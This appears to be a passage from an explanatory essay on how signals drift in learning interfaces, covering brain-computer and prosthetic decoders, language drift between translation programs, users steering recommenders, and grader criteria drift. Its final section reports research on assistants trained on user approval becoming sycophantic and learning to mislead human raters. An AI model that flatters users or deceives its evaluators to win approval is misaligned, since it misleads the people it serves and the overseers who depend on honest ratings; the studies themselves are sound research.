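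The final rotations clustered around two angles. Some people ended up with a normal mouse and others with one rotated 180 degrees, so pushing left moved the cursor right. The algorithm found an interface each person could use, but it did not favor the direction the person meant over the opposite one.

On a seven-point scale, people agreed much more strongly that the system had improved over time when it was learning than when it was not (5.83 against 3.33). Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether they felt in control (4.92 against 4.08) or whether the system responded as they expected (4.75 against 4.17). With only twelve people, the study could easily have missed a real improvement in either.

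In a harder test, one of the researchers played Lunar Lander with hand gestures, using a webcam that measured four distances between his thumb and fingertips. After 200 games he usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed. The interface never learned to fire the left thruster by itself, but he could descend without tilting by alternating between firing the left thruster with the main engine and firing the right thruster alone. This shows that the score can be used to find a workable mapping with eight adjustable numbers. But because the player had helped design the method, the test is poor evidence of how easily other people would learn to use it.

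### Why normal and inverted tie

Mutual information depends on how probable events are and not on what they mean. If every "left" becomes "right" and every "right" becomes "left", the probabilities move to new labels but keep their values. For any one-to-one relabelling f,

H(f(x)) = H(x) and H(f(x) | y) = H(x | y), so I(f(x); y) = I(x; y)

This explains why a normal and an inverted mouse tie, but it would make a quarter turn tie with them too. The algorithm avoided quarter turns because of how people behaved. One participant wrote that a 90-degree rotation was the hardest, whereas at 180 degrees they could imagine doing the opposite of what they normally did. With difficult rotations, people wandered and got stuck at the edge of the screen. Pushing the cursor against the edge doesn't move it, so its position gives little information about the command, which probably lowered the score. So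 the algorithm relied on people's ability to reverse a direction in their heads. An inverted mouse does little harm to someone who can do this, but anyone else would have an interface that scores well and moves the cursor the wrong way.

The score can differ greatly from success, as an invented example shows. A lamp can be red, green, blue or white, and its remote has a button for each colour. The state is the lamp's current colour, and the command is the button pressed. All four colours are equally common, and so are the buttons. H(x) is 2 bits, so no user can score more than 2 bits.

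Ada's remote is broken, and the lamp changes colour at random. She habitually presses the button that matches its current colour. Her commands are completely predictable from the state, so I(s; x) = 2 − 0 = 2 bits. They have no effect on the next colour, so I(x; s′ | s) = 0.

Ben picks colours at random, regardless of what the lamp is showing, so I(s; x) = 2 − 2 = 0. His remote works, so the next colour is always the one he pressed, and I(x; s′ | s) = 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

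Cleo's remote also gives her full control, but each button produces the next colour in the list and she hasn't noticed. Dan's remote produces the colour he picks half the time and a random colour the rest of the time.

| User | State to command | Command to next state | Score | Gets the colour they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada: copies the lamp, no control | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits | 25% (luck) |
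| Ben: full control, ignores the lamp | 0 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Cleo: full control, wrong labels | 0 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0% |
| Dan: obeyed half the time | 0 | 0.45 bits | 0.45 bits | 62.5% |

Dan gets what he wants much more often than Ada or Cleo but has less than a quarter of their score.

People rarely press buttons just to match a display. They usually have a goal and change their behaviour when an interface fails, so there is good reason to expect the score to work fairly well on average, as it did in the recordings. But the problem in Ada's case can arise without such an odd habit. If a cursor wandered by itself and the user kept trying to push it back to a fixed target, the pushes would depend closely on the cursor's position, even if they had no effect. Part of the score would then rise because the user was struggling.

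### Signals in the other direction

Some interfaces send signals to a person instead of receiving them. Christie and Losey (2024), in *LIMIT*, give the example of a lost phone whose position is known to a device with two strips of lights. The person has to walk to the phone by interpreting the lights. The device has no information about what the person is trying to do. It learns which lights to show by maximising the information between the phone's position, θ, and the person's action, a:

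I(a; θ | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s, θ)

The score is high if the person might walk in any direction but always goes the same way for the same position of the phone. The software approximates this score with three neural networks. One models how the person reacts to the lights, another chooses the lights, and the third estimates the phone's position from the person's predicted movements. The software gives more weight to recent data because the person is learning too.

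Christie and Losey point out that this score has the same limitation. Suppose the device shows blue when the phone is on the right and red when it is on the left, but the person goes left for blue and right for red. The person's movements correspond perfectly to the phone's position, so the score is as high as it can be, even though the person walks away from the phone every time. Christie and Losey expect people to notice the mistake and switch directions.

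People could do so in their experiments because the researchers revealed the right answer after each attempt. Eleven people used lights, musical notes and air-filled bags wrapped around a robot arm, both with the information score and with an interface trained directly on task success. With the lights, people made significantly smaller errors when the interface used the information score. With the notes and the air bags, their errors were about the same, but they moved less and finished sooner. In an earlier online test, 37 people made smaller errors with the information score than with randomly chosen signals, although that interface did not adapt to them. The interface trained on task success was based on the algorithm from *First Contact* but used success as its score, so the study did not test the score that Reddy and colleagues proposed. It also did not test what happens when people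 never find out where the phone was.

Christie and Losey also describe a case in which a higher information score would do harm. A driver going straight ahead shouldn't react every time a pedestrian walks along the opposite pavement. But an interface that maximises the information between pedestrians and the driver's actions could learn to make the driver speed up and slow down for no reason. Christie and Losey suggest adding a measure of the task itself to the score.

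### Does learning always add information?

Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent claim about information scores in *A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces*. They argue that in a closed loop with effective learning, the information between intent and signal does not fall on average, and that it levels off at a ceiling set by the recording equipment. If this held generally, it would remove the worry that signals become less informative about intent as people and decoders adapt to each other.

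The fifth assumption of Fu and colleagues' theorem is that users change their brain activity in a way that makes different intents easier to distinguish, so that expected information never decreases. The proof adds only that a quantity that never decreases and has a ceiling must level off. The theorem's conclusion, that long-run accuracy cannot exceed the best accuracy the signals allow, is true of any decoder, whether or not anyone is learning. A guarantee would be most useful when feedback is poor, when brain activity changes in a direction that doesn't suit the task, or when the signals drift too much, but Fu and colleagues acknowledge that information can fall or fluctuate under those conditions.

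Even if the assumption holds, the person could lose something. Suppose a woman uses four commands equally often, and her brain signals for them overlap, so that the signals carry 0.64 bits and the best decoder is right 70% of the time. She gives up two of the commands because she finds them too unreliable. If her signals for the other two don't overlap, they carry 1 bit and the decoder is always right. Information and accuracy have both risen, but if she would still like to use all four commands, the interface now gives her the one she wants only half the time, down from 70%. Fu and colleagues' model allows for this, because in it a person's next intent depends on what the system has just decoded.

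A worked example from Fu and colleagues shows that the number of bits a decoder conveys can be a poor guide to how often it is right. Four flickering targets on a screen represent four commands, and the user's intent carries 2 bits. They assume that 1.25 bits survive recording through three scalp electrodes, and calculate that no decoder could then be right more than 87.3% of the time. These figures come from chosen values, not an experiment. Suppose a decoder reaches 87.3% and makes each of the three possible errors equally often. If its output labels were shifted by one place, it would still convey 1.25 bits but be right only 4.2% of the time.

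A standard formula for brain interfaces turns accuracy into bits. With C possible commands and accuracy P, the information per command is

log₂C + P·log₂P + (1 − P)·log₂((1 − P)/(C − 1))

Dividing the bits per command by the time each command takes gives the *information transfer rate*. For the four targets at 87.3% accuracy and four seconds per command, the rate is 1.25 bits per command, or about 19 bits a minute. At 25%, the accuracy of pure guessing, the formula gives zero. At 0% it gives 0.42 bits per command, because a decoder that is always wrong still rules out one option. Engineers therefore need to report accuracy along with bits.

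### Offline accuracy and everyday use

Accuracy is how often the decoder gets the right answer. Researchers usually measure it on stored recordings. A person makes a series of prompted gestures without seeing any response, and software later tries to identify each one. This test leaves out the corrections a person can make when using a prosthetic hand and seeing what it does.

*Effect of User Practice on Prosthetic Finger Control* summarises studies that compare algorithms' accuracy on recordings with how well people control them in real time. In one of them, Jiang and colleagues tested three algorithms for controlling wrist movements from muscle signals. The algorithms differed significantly in accuracy on recordings but performed about equally well in real-time use. Correlations between the offline and real-time measures were weak and mostly not significant. Ortiz-Catalan and colleagues,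 in 2015, and Vujaklija and colleagues reported similar findings for decoders that choose from a fixed set of gestures. *Real-time robustness evaluation of regression based myoelectric control against arm position change* describes a study of three algorithms, probably the one by Jiang and colleagues, in which everyone achieved generally good control even though some people's offline scores were below 40%.

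People can also adapt when signals change. In *User adaptation in Myoelectric Man-Machine Interfaces*, Hahne, Markovic and Farina (2017) disturbed the muscle signals of ten able-bodied people and one person with an amputation below the elbow. They compared a decoder that picks one of several movements with one that converts muscle activity into continuous motion. In tests on recorded signals, the disturbances affected both about equally. *Effect of User Practice* reports that when people could see the result and adjust their muscles, the continuous decoder coped better than its offline performance had suggested. This is likely because people can correct a slightly wrong continuous movement as it happens, whereas with a fixed set of movements they have to wait until the decoder picks the wrong one, a difference that offline comparisons do not capture.

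*Effect of User Practice* also attributes the weak correlations to people's ability to adapt, but part of the reason may be that all three decoders were accurate enough that people could correct their errors and the remaining differences hardly mattered. This does not show that a very inaccurate decoder would work. *Human-in-the-Loop Myoelectric Pattern Recognition Control of an Arm-Support Robot to Improve Reaching* reports that when stroke survivors made movements the decoder had not been trained on, average offline error rates were too high for a usable controller. It adds that stroke may limit people's ability to adjust their muscles in real time, so findings from people without a disability may be too optimistic for stroke survivors.

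Offline accuracy can also overestimate how well a decoder works in everyday life, which involves movements, arm positions and distractions that are absent from a laboratory recording. According to the review *The Need to Work Arm in Arm*, people may complete up to 30% fewer tasks than the decoder's accuracy suggests. *Translating Research on Myoelectric Control into Clinics* compares offline accuracy with clinical scores in seven men with forearm amputations, all experienced prosthesis users, to illustrate the case for clinical testing, without claiming that so small a sample is conclusive.

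Later research on prostheses has mostly confirmed that offline accuracy is only loosely connected to performance in real use. *Context-informed incremental learning improves both the performance and resilience of myoelectric control* notes that other offline measures may predict real use better than accuracy does, but that the best test is a more realistic task, such as a simple virtual environment. One reason it gives is that people concentrate on making a clean gesture during calibration, but in use they are also thinking about the cup they want to pick up. Feedback may also affect accuracy. *Intuitive real-time control strategy for high-density myoelectric hand prosthesis* cites work by Côté-Allard and colleagues in which people who could see the decoder's output kept its accuracy higher over time than people who couldn't.

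Accuracy and real performance sometimes improve together. *Long-Term Mutual Training for the CYBATHLON BCI Race With a Tetraplegic Pilot* follows a paralysed man who trained for 14 months to race in a competition for people who use assistive technology. He raced using four kinds of mental activity, including imagining foot movements and doing subtraction. His classification accuracy rose significantly while his race times fell significantly, and the gains carried over to the competitions. But the study covers one person who practised a great deal, and accuracy and race time are probably closely related in a race that consists of giving the right command at the right moment.

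### Accuracy as a measure of skill

Accuracy measured during use includes the person's corrections, but it combines the person's performance with the decoder's. *Adaptive multi-degree of freedom Brain Computer Interface using online feedback* (Nguyen, Karavas and Artemiadis, 2019) cites an argument by Lotte and colleagues that accuracy is a poor measure of how well someone is learning to use a brain interface. Accuracy can rise when only the software has improved, and fall when the person is tired or distracted. The paper adds that no measure shows with certainty whether an updated decoder is moving towards or away from the user's intent.

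In their own experiment, Nguyen and colleagues had eight participants control a simulated swarm of robots by imagining moving the left or right hand or saying a long or short word. They measured accuracy, which commands the decoder confused, how well the recordings for different commands separated, and how much the recordings varied. The separation of the recordings depends mostly on the signals a person produces, so it is closer to a measure of skill than accuracy is. They report that every participant improved. In the first four runs after calibration, however, the swarm moved only when the decoder was right. The software could hide the errors because it already had the right answers, but someone using the interface at home would have seen them.

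*Co-adaptive Training Improves Efficacy of a Multi-Day EEG-Based Motor Imagery BCI Training* (Abu-Rmileh, Zakkay and colleagues, 2019) shows how hard it is to separate the person's learning from the decoder's using accuracy alone. Eighteen people trained for four days, imagining squeezing a ball with the left or right hand to shoot at spaceships. After the first day, half of them kept the same decoder, while the other half got a new one after every run, fitted to the two most recent runs. From the start of the second day to the end of the fourth, accuracy, measured as the share of target ships destroyed, fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points with the fixed decoder and rose by 11.3 with the updated one.

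Abu-Rmileh and colleagues conclude that the people with the updated decoder had changed their brain activity. They argue that the improvement could not have come from a growing dataset, because each new decoder used the same amount of data. But the data were also more recent, and a decoder fitted to the last two runs can adjust to the electrodes' position that day, which raises accuracy even if the person hasn't learned anything. The group with the updated decoder also had a lower accuracy at the end of the first day, 75.3% against 80.1%, so it had more room to improve. The researchers looked for brain activity associated with better performance only in the four people who had improved most. The correlation was 0.90 in one of them and between 0.31 and 0.35 in the others. The experiment supports updating the decoder, but it does not establish how much anyone learned.

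### When the signal comes from the face

Even perfect accuracy may not mean that a brain interface is reading the brain, because scalp electrodes also record eye movements and muscle activity in the face and jaw. Fu and colleagues show how this affects information scores. If intent affects the signal only through brain activity, the signal cannot contain more information about intent than the brain activity does. A muscle that tenses with the intent provides a second route, so the signal can contain more information about intent than the brain activity contributes, and decoding of brain activity looks better than it is. Fu and colleagues believe such effects are one reason some results in the field are hard to reproduce.

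Training makes this worse, especially early on, when people can easily tense a muscle but cannot yet produce distinct patterns of brain activity. Suppose Oskar is learning to move a cursor to the right by imagining a hand movement and to the left by relaxing. The effort makes him clench his jaw, without realising it, in 90% of his attempts to go right and 10% of his attempts to go left. A decoder that reads only the clench is right 90% of the time. The signal carries 0.53 bits about his intent, even if his brain activity carries none. If the software retrains on these attempts, it gives the clench more weight. The cursor then responds better when he clenches, so he does it more consistently.

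If Oskar only wants the cursor to reach the target, he is getting what he wants. But if he has a disease that will eventually paralyse his face, he is practising a skill he will lose, and he can't tell this from his accuracy.

Researchers try to keep muscle and eye activity out of the recorded signals with instructions and filters. Abu-Rmileh and colleagues asked participants to avoid unnecessary muscle and eye movements, and their equipment removed signals above 30 Hz. Nguyen and colleagues told people not to move while imagining words, and kept only signals between 8 and 70 Hz, partly to reduce muscle activity, but jaw and face muscles are also active within that range. Four of their 64 electrodes tracked eye movements and the other 60 provided the decoder's input, so none was set aside to record the jaw, although two of the four tasks were to imagine speaking.

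## How signals change meaning on both sides

Oskar's clenched jaw came to mean "right", although nobody chose that meaning. Words, likes and grades can change meaning too. A program may keep using a word that has lost its ordinary meaning, and a person may press "like" to influence which songs come next, not because the song was good. Such changes do no harm if everyone who reads the signal knows the new meaning, but they cause trouble when one reader has learned it and another hasn't.

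### Two translators and one reward

*Language drift* is the loss of ordinary grammar and word meanings in the language of programs trained only on whether a task succeeds. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured it with two translation programs. The first translated French into English, and the second translated that English into German without seeing the French.

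The researchers trained each program separately on translated TED talks, then trained the pair together on captions for 30,000 photographs. In this second stage, the first program's reward was

R = log p(correct German caption | English message)

where p is the probability that the second program gave to the correct German after reading the message. The second program meanwhile learned to get the German right from whatever messages it received. Nothing in R depends on whether the message is good English.

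Lee and colleagues scored both languages with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely the words and short phrases in a translation match those in a human translation. They used the English captions only for scoring, not to train the pair. The German score is therefore the proxy score, and the English score is a reference measure for anyone who wants messages people can read.

| Second stage of training | English messages | German output |
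|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second program learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, reward for German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both learn, extra reward for likely English | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Both learn, extra rewards for likely English and for matching the photograph | 24.8 | 28.1 |

When only German was rewarded, the German score rose by 8 points and the English score fell by 15. The researchers had capped the length of the messages, which otherwise filled up with repeated words, so length does not explain the fall. For a photograph of an old man in a black jacket, one message began "a old teaching black watching on the table", but the German still described an older man in black looking at the table. One pair used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test captions where the human translator had written "child", although no training text connected the two words.

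Between the two programs, "punk" is a recoding, since one writes it to mean a child and the other reads it that way. For a person checking the English messages, the same change is drift from intent. If the researchers had wanted only German captions, they would have had no complaint about it. The code was not perfect even for the two programs. For a toddler eating a snack at a table, the message again contained "punk", but the German caption described a child reading a book.

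The extra reward for likely English, which came from a language model, restored much of the grammar but did not tie the words to what they described. Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion". A language model would accept "democracy is a political system" instead, much as a speech decoder's language model may accept a fluent sentence that the user never meant. The photograph reward ties the words to their subject by using a separate model to score how well the message fits the picture. The researchers saw no swaps like "punk" when they used both rewards. The photograph reward alone raised the English score only to 14.2.

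The extra rewards improved the German translations as well as the readability of the messages. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints narrowed the search to more useful kinds of message. The pair still scored below a program that translated French directly into German, which scored 30.7.

### A remedy that has to keep running

Photographs are not available for most tasks. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, proposed a remedy that needs no outside information about meaning. It works in rounds:

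1. Copy the current pair of programs. The copy is the teacher and the original is the student.
2. Train the teacher for a short time on the task alone, so that it gets better at the task and begins to drift.
3. Have the teacher write messages for many training examples.
4. Train the student to imitate those messages, but only for a limited number of steps.
5. Let the student's partner adjust to the new messages, then start again.

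Because step 4 limits the student's learning time, the student picks up regular patterns more easily than the teacher's odd habits, and much of the private code is lost in copying. This idea comes from research on how human languages keep their structure as one generation learns from the last.

Lu and colleagues first tried seeded iterated learning on a game with 3,125 objects, in which one program had to name an object's five properties and a second had to reconstruct the object. After ordinary training on the task alone, the second program got more properties right than the first had named correctly, so the pair had a private code in which some wrong words led to right answers. Seeded iterated learning scored higher on both measures. If the teacher's training was too short, the imitation kept interrupting progress on the task, and if it was too long, the teacher had already drifted by the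 time the student copied it.

They then repeated the translation experiment with a slightly different training method. Training on the task alone raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German by 12.6 and kept the English at its starting level. The main competing method combined the task with continued training on human translations. When that training had little weight, the German score was nearly the same but the English drifted, while the two heavier weights stopped the drift but left the German 0.9 or 3.6 points lower.

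The researchers also stopped their method after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and went back to ordinary training. Each time, the English score immediately began to drop sharply while the German score kept rising. The method had suppressed the drift only while it was in use, and even 60,000 steps of good English did not give the pair lasting resistance to it.

Errors on rare words persisted, and the messages matched the photographs no better than before. Later that year, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) reported in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* that models trained by the seeded method assigned too low a probability to human text, while the rival method could collapse late in training. Combining the two methods reduced both problems in the translation game.

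*Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of research on languages that emerge between programs, points out that human languages also change as speakers adapt to each other's conventions. But a person who called children "punks" would soon meet someone who misunderstood, while the two translators communicated only with each other.

Lee's translators were small recurrent networks with 256 hidden units, and their scores do not carry over to today's far larger language models. Lee and colleagues expected their findings to apply to any generative language model fine-tuned in this way, because a reward for success alone gives a model of any size no reason to keep ordinary meanings. To learn how far a particular large model drifts, researchers have to test that model.

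### Refusing money to teach an AI

People who know that a system is learning from them have a reason to change their signals that the translators lacked. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Participants responded to proposals from other people or from an AI, and the researchers told some of them that their choices would train an AI to make proposals.

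*Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants and payouts between $1 and $6. People who thought they were training an AI held out for a fair share more often, even when this cost them money. They did so whether or not they could benefit from the trained AI themselves.

People can change what an AI learns by refusing its offers. In an invented example, an AI proposer divides $10 and is scored on the money it keeps. In ordinary play, people accept an offer of $2 seven times in ten and an offer of $4 nine times in ten. Offering $2 then earns the AI $5.60 on average and offering $4 earns $5.40, so it learns to offer $2. If people who know they are training it accept $2 only half the time, that offer earns $4.00 on average, and the AI learns to offer $4. The responders give up some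 money by refusing but get fairer offers.

Treiman and colleagues later invited participants back and told them that their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained the AI kept up their changed behaviour, which the researchers attribute to habit. But Kool cautioned that nobody had asked participants about their motives. The mention of AI training may have brought out an existing dislike of unfair offers rather than a wish to teach the AI. People held out even with no prospect of benefit, which fits either explanation.

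### Steering a music player

Recommendation systems give people a more everyday reason to shape their signals. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, distinguish two kinds of user. Let U(Z, B) be how much a person gains from responding to an item Z with behaviour B, such as watching a video or skipping it. A naive user chooses whatever B makes U(Z, B) highest now. A strategic user tries to make the total over all T items as high as possible:

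U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

The difference matters because the user believes that each response affects which items come later. Suppose a cat video is worth 1 to a user, who believes that watching it will bring five more, also worth 1 each. Skipping it would bring five videos on other subjects, worth 3 each. Watching gives a total of 6, and skipping gives 15. The strategic user therefore skips a video they would have enjoyed, and the system records a lack of interest in cats. Like the person who leads in the bar game of Chasnov and colleagues, this user takes the machine's response into account. But this user only has beliefs about how the algorithm will respond, and those beliefs may be wrong.

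To test whether people really do this, Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people. They analysed data from 657, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour. Everyone listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random from a fixed collection, whatever people clicked, so different songs could not explain differences in behaviour between groups.

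The instructions led half of the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end and the other half to think the study was about the general public's taste. Before the second session, some read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, some read that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and the rest read nothing about the algorithm.

People who read about likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who read about listening time. Expecting recommendations also changed almost every kind of behaviour the researchers measured.

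People may have pressed "like" more often because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Cen and colleagues respond with their second result, that people behaved differently depending on whether they expected recommendations. Someone who was only trying to please the researchers would have had little reason to do that. This is a good answer, though the two introductions also described the purpose of the study differently, which could have affected behaviour in other ways. Playing random songs made the comparison clean, but it also meant that no one's clicks could improve the next song. The listening sessions therefore cannot show whether strategic behaviour gets people better songs.

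In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants reported strategic behaviour on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked so they wouldn't see too many similar ones. Others used a browser's private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods. The question gave examples of "talking" to an algorithm and hiding things from it, which may have prompted some people to agree, but many described specific habits that the question did not mention.

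### Standards that change during grading

People who grade a chatbot's replies may change their signals without trying to influence the system. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also discover their criteria by grading.

EvalGen is a tool for people who develop products with language models and need automatic checks on the output. A language model suggests criteria, such as a maximum length, and writes several possible checks for each. Meanwhile, the user grades sample outputs with a thumbs up or down. The tool then keeps the checks that agree best with those grades, based on how many thumbs-down outputs each check catches and how many thumbs-up outputs it fails.

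Nine practitioners tried the tool on a task adapted from a real product. Some started with criteria and others graded outputs first, but even those who graded first revised their criteria as they went on and went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before seeing the outputs. A study of nine people on one task can show that people revise their criteria while grading, but it is too small to show how often they do.

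The effect on an automatic check can be large. Suppose that Leila grades 16 replies, six of which contain an apology. She passes the first three apologies, then realises that they annoy her and marks the other three as bad. She marks the rest of the replies as good. A check that fails every apology catches all three replies she marked as bad, but it also fails 3 of her 13 good ones, or 23%, which the tool would count against the check even though it is the one she now wants. If she regrades the first three as bad, the check agrees with her perfectly.

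Going back is an improvement if Leila always disliked apologies and has only now noticed. If reading many replies has made her stricter, what she wants has changed and the new grades are right for today. If she becomes more lenient because she is tired of rejecting replies, the share of thumbs up would rise although the replies had not improved, which is drift from intent. A single changed grade could also be noise, as with the people in the study by Keswani and colleagues who answered the same question differently.

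Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, describe a tool designed around the fact that standards change. When a reply is wrong, the user marks it and writes a short reason. The software generates similar cases for the user to label, then helps revise the instructions that steer the model. It keeps all the labelled cases, so the test set grows along with the instructions. In a study with 16 people, participants wrote more specific instructions and built larger test sets with the tool than with a simpler system, and the model's behaviour matched their intentions better.

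The written reasons help most in telling a new standard from a slip, because a slip has no reason behind it. But the person who labels the test cases also directs revisions to the instructions, and the automatic judge learns from the same labels. The growing test set can show that a revision has broken something that used to work, but it cannot easily show that the person has begun to accept worse replies. One developer whom Lee and Kahng interviewed adjusted prompts for two months and saw accuracy rise, until "at some point we just had to settle".

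### Showing people what the robot has inferred

People also change their signals when they can see the system's guess. Someone who shares control with a robot arm but can't see its guess has to judge from the arm's movement which object it is heading for. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, tested a screen that displays the robot's estimate for each object as a percentage.

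In an online study, 25 people watched an animated arm start to move and chose whether to guide it or let it carry on. They let it carry on significantly more often when they could see the percentages. Ten other people, who used a gamepad to steer a real arm to a green cube, also gave significantly less input when they could see the percentages. Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that people let go when the robot is right and step in more when it is wrong. The tests they report compare total input, which supports the first claim, but they report no separate test of the second.

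Every trial in these first studies had an assigned goal and ended only when the arm reached it, so nobody could settle for the wrong thing, as Rosa does with her lamp. The studies show that people let go of a robot sooner when it is going the right way, but not whether they would also let go when it is going the wrong way.

If people change their behaviour when they see the estimate, the robot should read their behaviour differently too. Let s be the position of the arm, a the person's push and θ a possible goal. The older rule assumes that a person with goal θ chooses pushes that make this cost low:

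Q = dist(s + a, θ) − dist(s, θ) + ‖a‖

The first two terms measure how much further from the goal the push takes the arm, and the last is effort. The revised rule multiplies the effort by b(θ), the probability that the robot displays for that goal:

Q = dist(s + a, θ) − dist(s, θ) + b(θ)·‖a‖

In both cases, the robot multiplies its previous probability for each goal by exp(−β·Q), where β sets how consistently the robot expects the person to act, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

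Suppose the screen shows 80% for a fork and 20% for a spoon, β is 1, and the person makes a push of length 1 that brings the arm equally close to both. Under the older rule, the push leaves the estimates unchanged. Under the revised rule, the estimate for the fork falls to 69%, because someone who wanted the fork and saw that the robot already expected it would have had little reason to push. Even a push straight towards the fork counts for less under the revised rule. If the spoon lies far off to one side, such a push raises the estimate for the fork to 86%, compared with 92% under the older rule.

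Letting go does not change the estimate under the rule as written, because Q is zero for every goal when there is no push. It does affect control, because the robot treats inaction as permission and the method raises its share of the movement step by step for as long as the person does nothing.

Twelve people then used a real robot arm for three kitchen tasks, such as fetching salt or pepper and bringing it to a plate. Each person tried the older method with and without the display, and the revised method with it. They gave significantly fewer inputs with the revised method in all three tasks and rated it better on control, assistance, prediction and adaptation. This is encouraging, but input is an imperfect measure of how well the robot inferred what people wanted, because a robot that takes over more quickly when someone lets go will also need less input, even if its guesses are no better.

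### When a changed signal is useful teaching

A changed signal is useful teaching if the learner adopts the new meaning and the person gets more of what they want. Of the four cases, recoding fits this description. The signal becomes distortion when the learner, or anyone else who uses the same data, still reads it the old way. The same signal can be both, as "punk" was.

For example, suppose Tariq likes every song by a singer he wants to hear more of, including songs that bore him. A platform that responds by playing more of the singer's work has interpreted his likes correctly. If it also takes his likes as a sign that the songs are good and plays the boring ones to people with similar taste, its recommendations to them rest on a distorted signal. The refusals in the ultimatum game work the same way. They are good data for an AI that should make fair offers, but not for an economist who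 wants to predict how people bargain when no AI is watching.

After the training ended, however, no AI system was learning from the refusals, so they could not be a recoding. The participants may have come to care more about fairness, in which case their wants had changed and refusing still got them what they wanted. Or they may have been refusing only out of habit, giving something up with no system left to teach. Their choices alone can't distinguish these explanations.

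Correcting a signal is the right response only when the person made a slip. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, studied a device that people operate by sipping and puffing through a straw, where a soft puff can easily come out hard. Two short tests measured each user's tendency to make mistakes. One tested whether users remembered the controls by showing them a movement and having them choose the breath for it. The other tested whether their breaths came out as intended by having them produce a named breath. When the software calculated with high confidence that a breath was a mistake, it blocked the breath or replaced it with the likely intended one. In a study with ten people, this significantly reduced completion time and frustration.

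Each breath had a fixed meaning, so any departure from it was an error. In an interface that learns, a departure may be the start of a new code. If Rosa's band had corrected her wrist flick to the nearest gesture it knew, it would have blocked a change that suited her. Slips usually vary from one attempt to the next, while a new habit repeats, so a designer can wait for a pattern before deciding whether the system should correct the signal or learn from it. But a pattern can also come from a slipped sensor or from a person who has given up, so the designer still has to find out what the person was trying to do.

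Designers can also avoid some of the confusion by giving each meaning its own signal. Tariq presses "like" both to say he enjoyed a song and to ask for more like it. With a separate button for each, he could ask for more of the singer without praising a song that bored him, and people who hide their guilty pleasures could say they enjoyed a song without asking for others like it. This only works if they trust the system to keep the two apart, because someone who believes every click counts as a request will go on hiding things.

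## Assistants trained on user approval

A thumbs up on a chatbot's reply can mean that the answer was right or only that it was pleasant to read. Developers turn such ratings into a reward and train assistants to earn more of it. This works as long as the replies people like are also the ones that help them. When they aren't, an assistant can learn to favour likeable replies over helpful ones. Later ratings may not expose the change, because using the assistant may also have changed what the raters like.

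### From a rating to a reward

Developers call training on predicted ratings *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. In the usual version, people pick the better of two replies to the same request, and a *reward model* gives each reply a number r that predicts their choices. A common formula for the chance that someone prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

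If people choose response A over response B 60% of the time, the reward model learns a score r that is higher for A by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. When developers train the assistant to raise r, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the version they started with.

Training on user approval can turn a slight preference among users into a habit in the assistant. Suppose reply A agrees with a user's mistaken belief, reply B politely corrects it, and four people in ten prefer B. The assistant starts out equally likely to write either. If the penalty for departing from its original behavior has weight β, the best strategy multiplies the odds of A by exp((r_A − r_B)/β), where r_A and r_B are the replies' learned rewards. With β at 0.1, the odds of A rise from 1 to 1 to about 58 to 1, so fewer than one reply in fifty contains the correction.

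According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that people comparing replies in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic were more likely to prefer those that matched a user's beliefs. Training against reward models sometimes increased agreement with users at the expense of truthfulness, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*.

Ordinary users rarely compare two replies, so developers mostly get a thumbs up or down on a single reply. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), an algorithm that trains directly on replies marked good or bad, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They expect developers to use such data more, because it is free and satisfied users are good for business.

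Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities. R\* is whether a reply is correct, and R^human is whether a person with limited time judges it correct. R^train is the automatic reward that stands in for that person, so any weakness in R^human passes into R^train.

Users then rate the new assistant's replies, and those ratings become training data. Approval can rise simply because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users enjoy flattery and give 90% of replies a thumbs up, while the other 300 dislike it and approve of 40%. Overall approval is 75%. If half of the 300 stop using the assistant, approval rises to 81% although no reply has improved. Yao describes a similar selection in long conversations, where dissatisfied users drop out and the feedback of those who stay shapes later replies.

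### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

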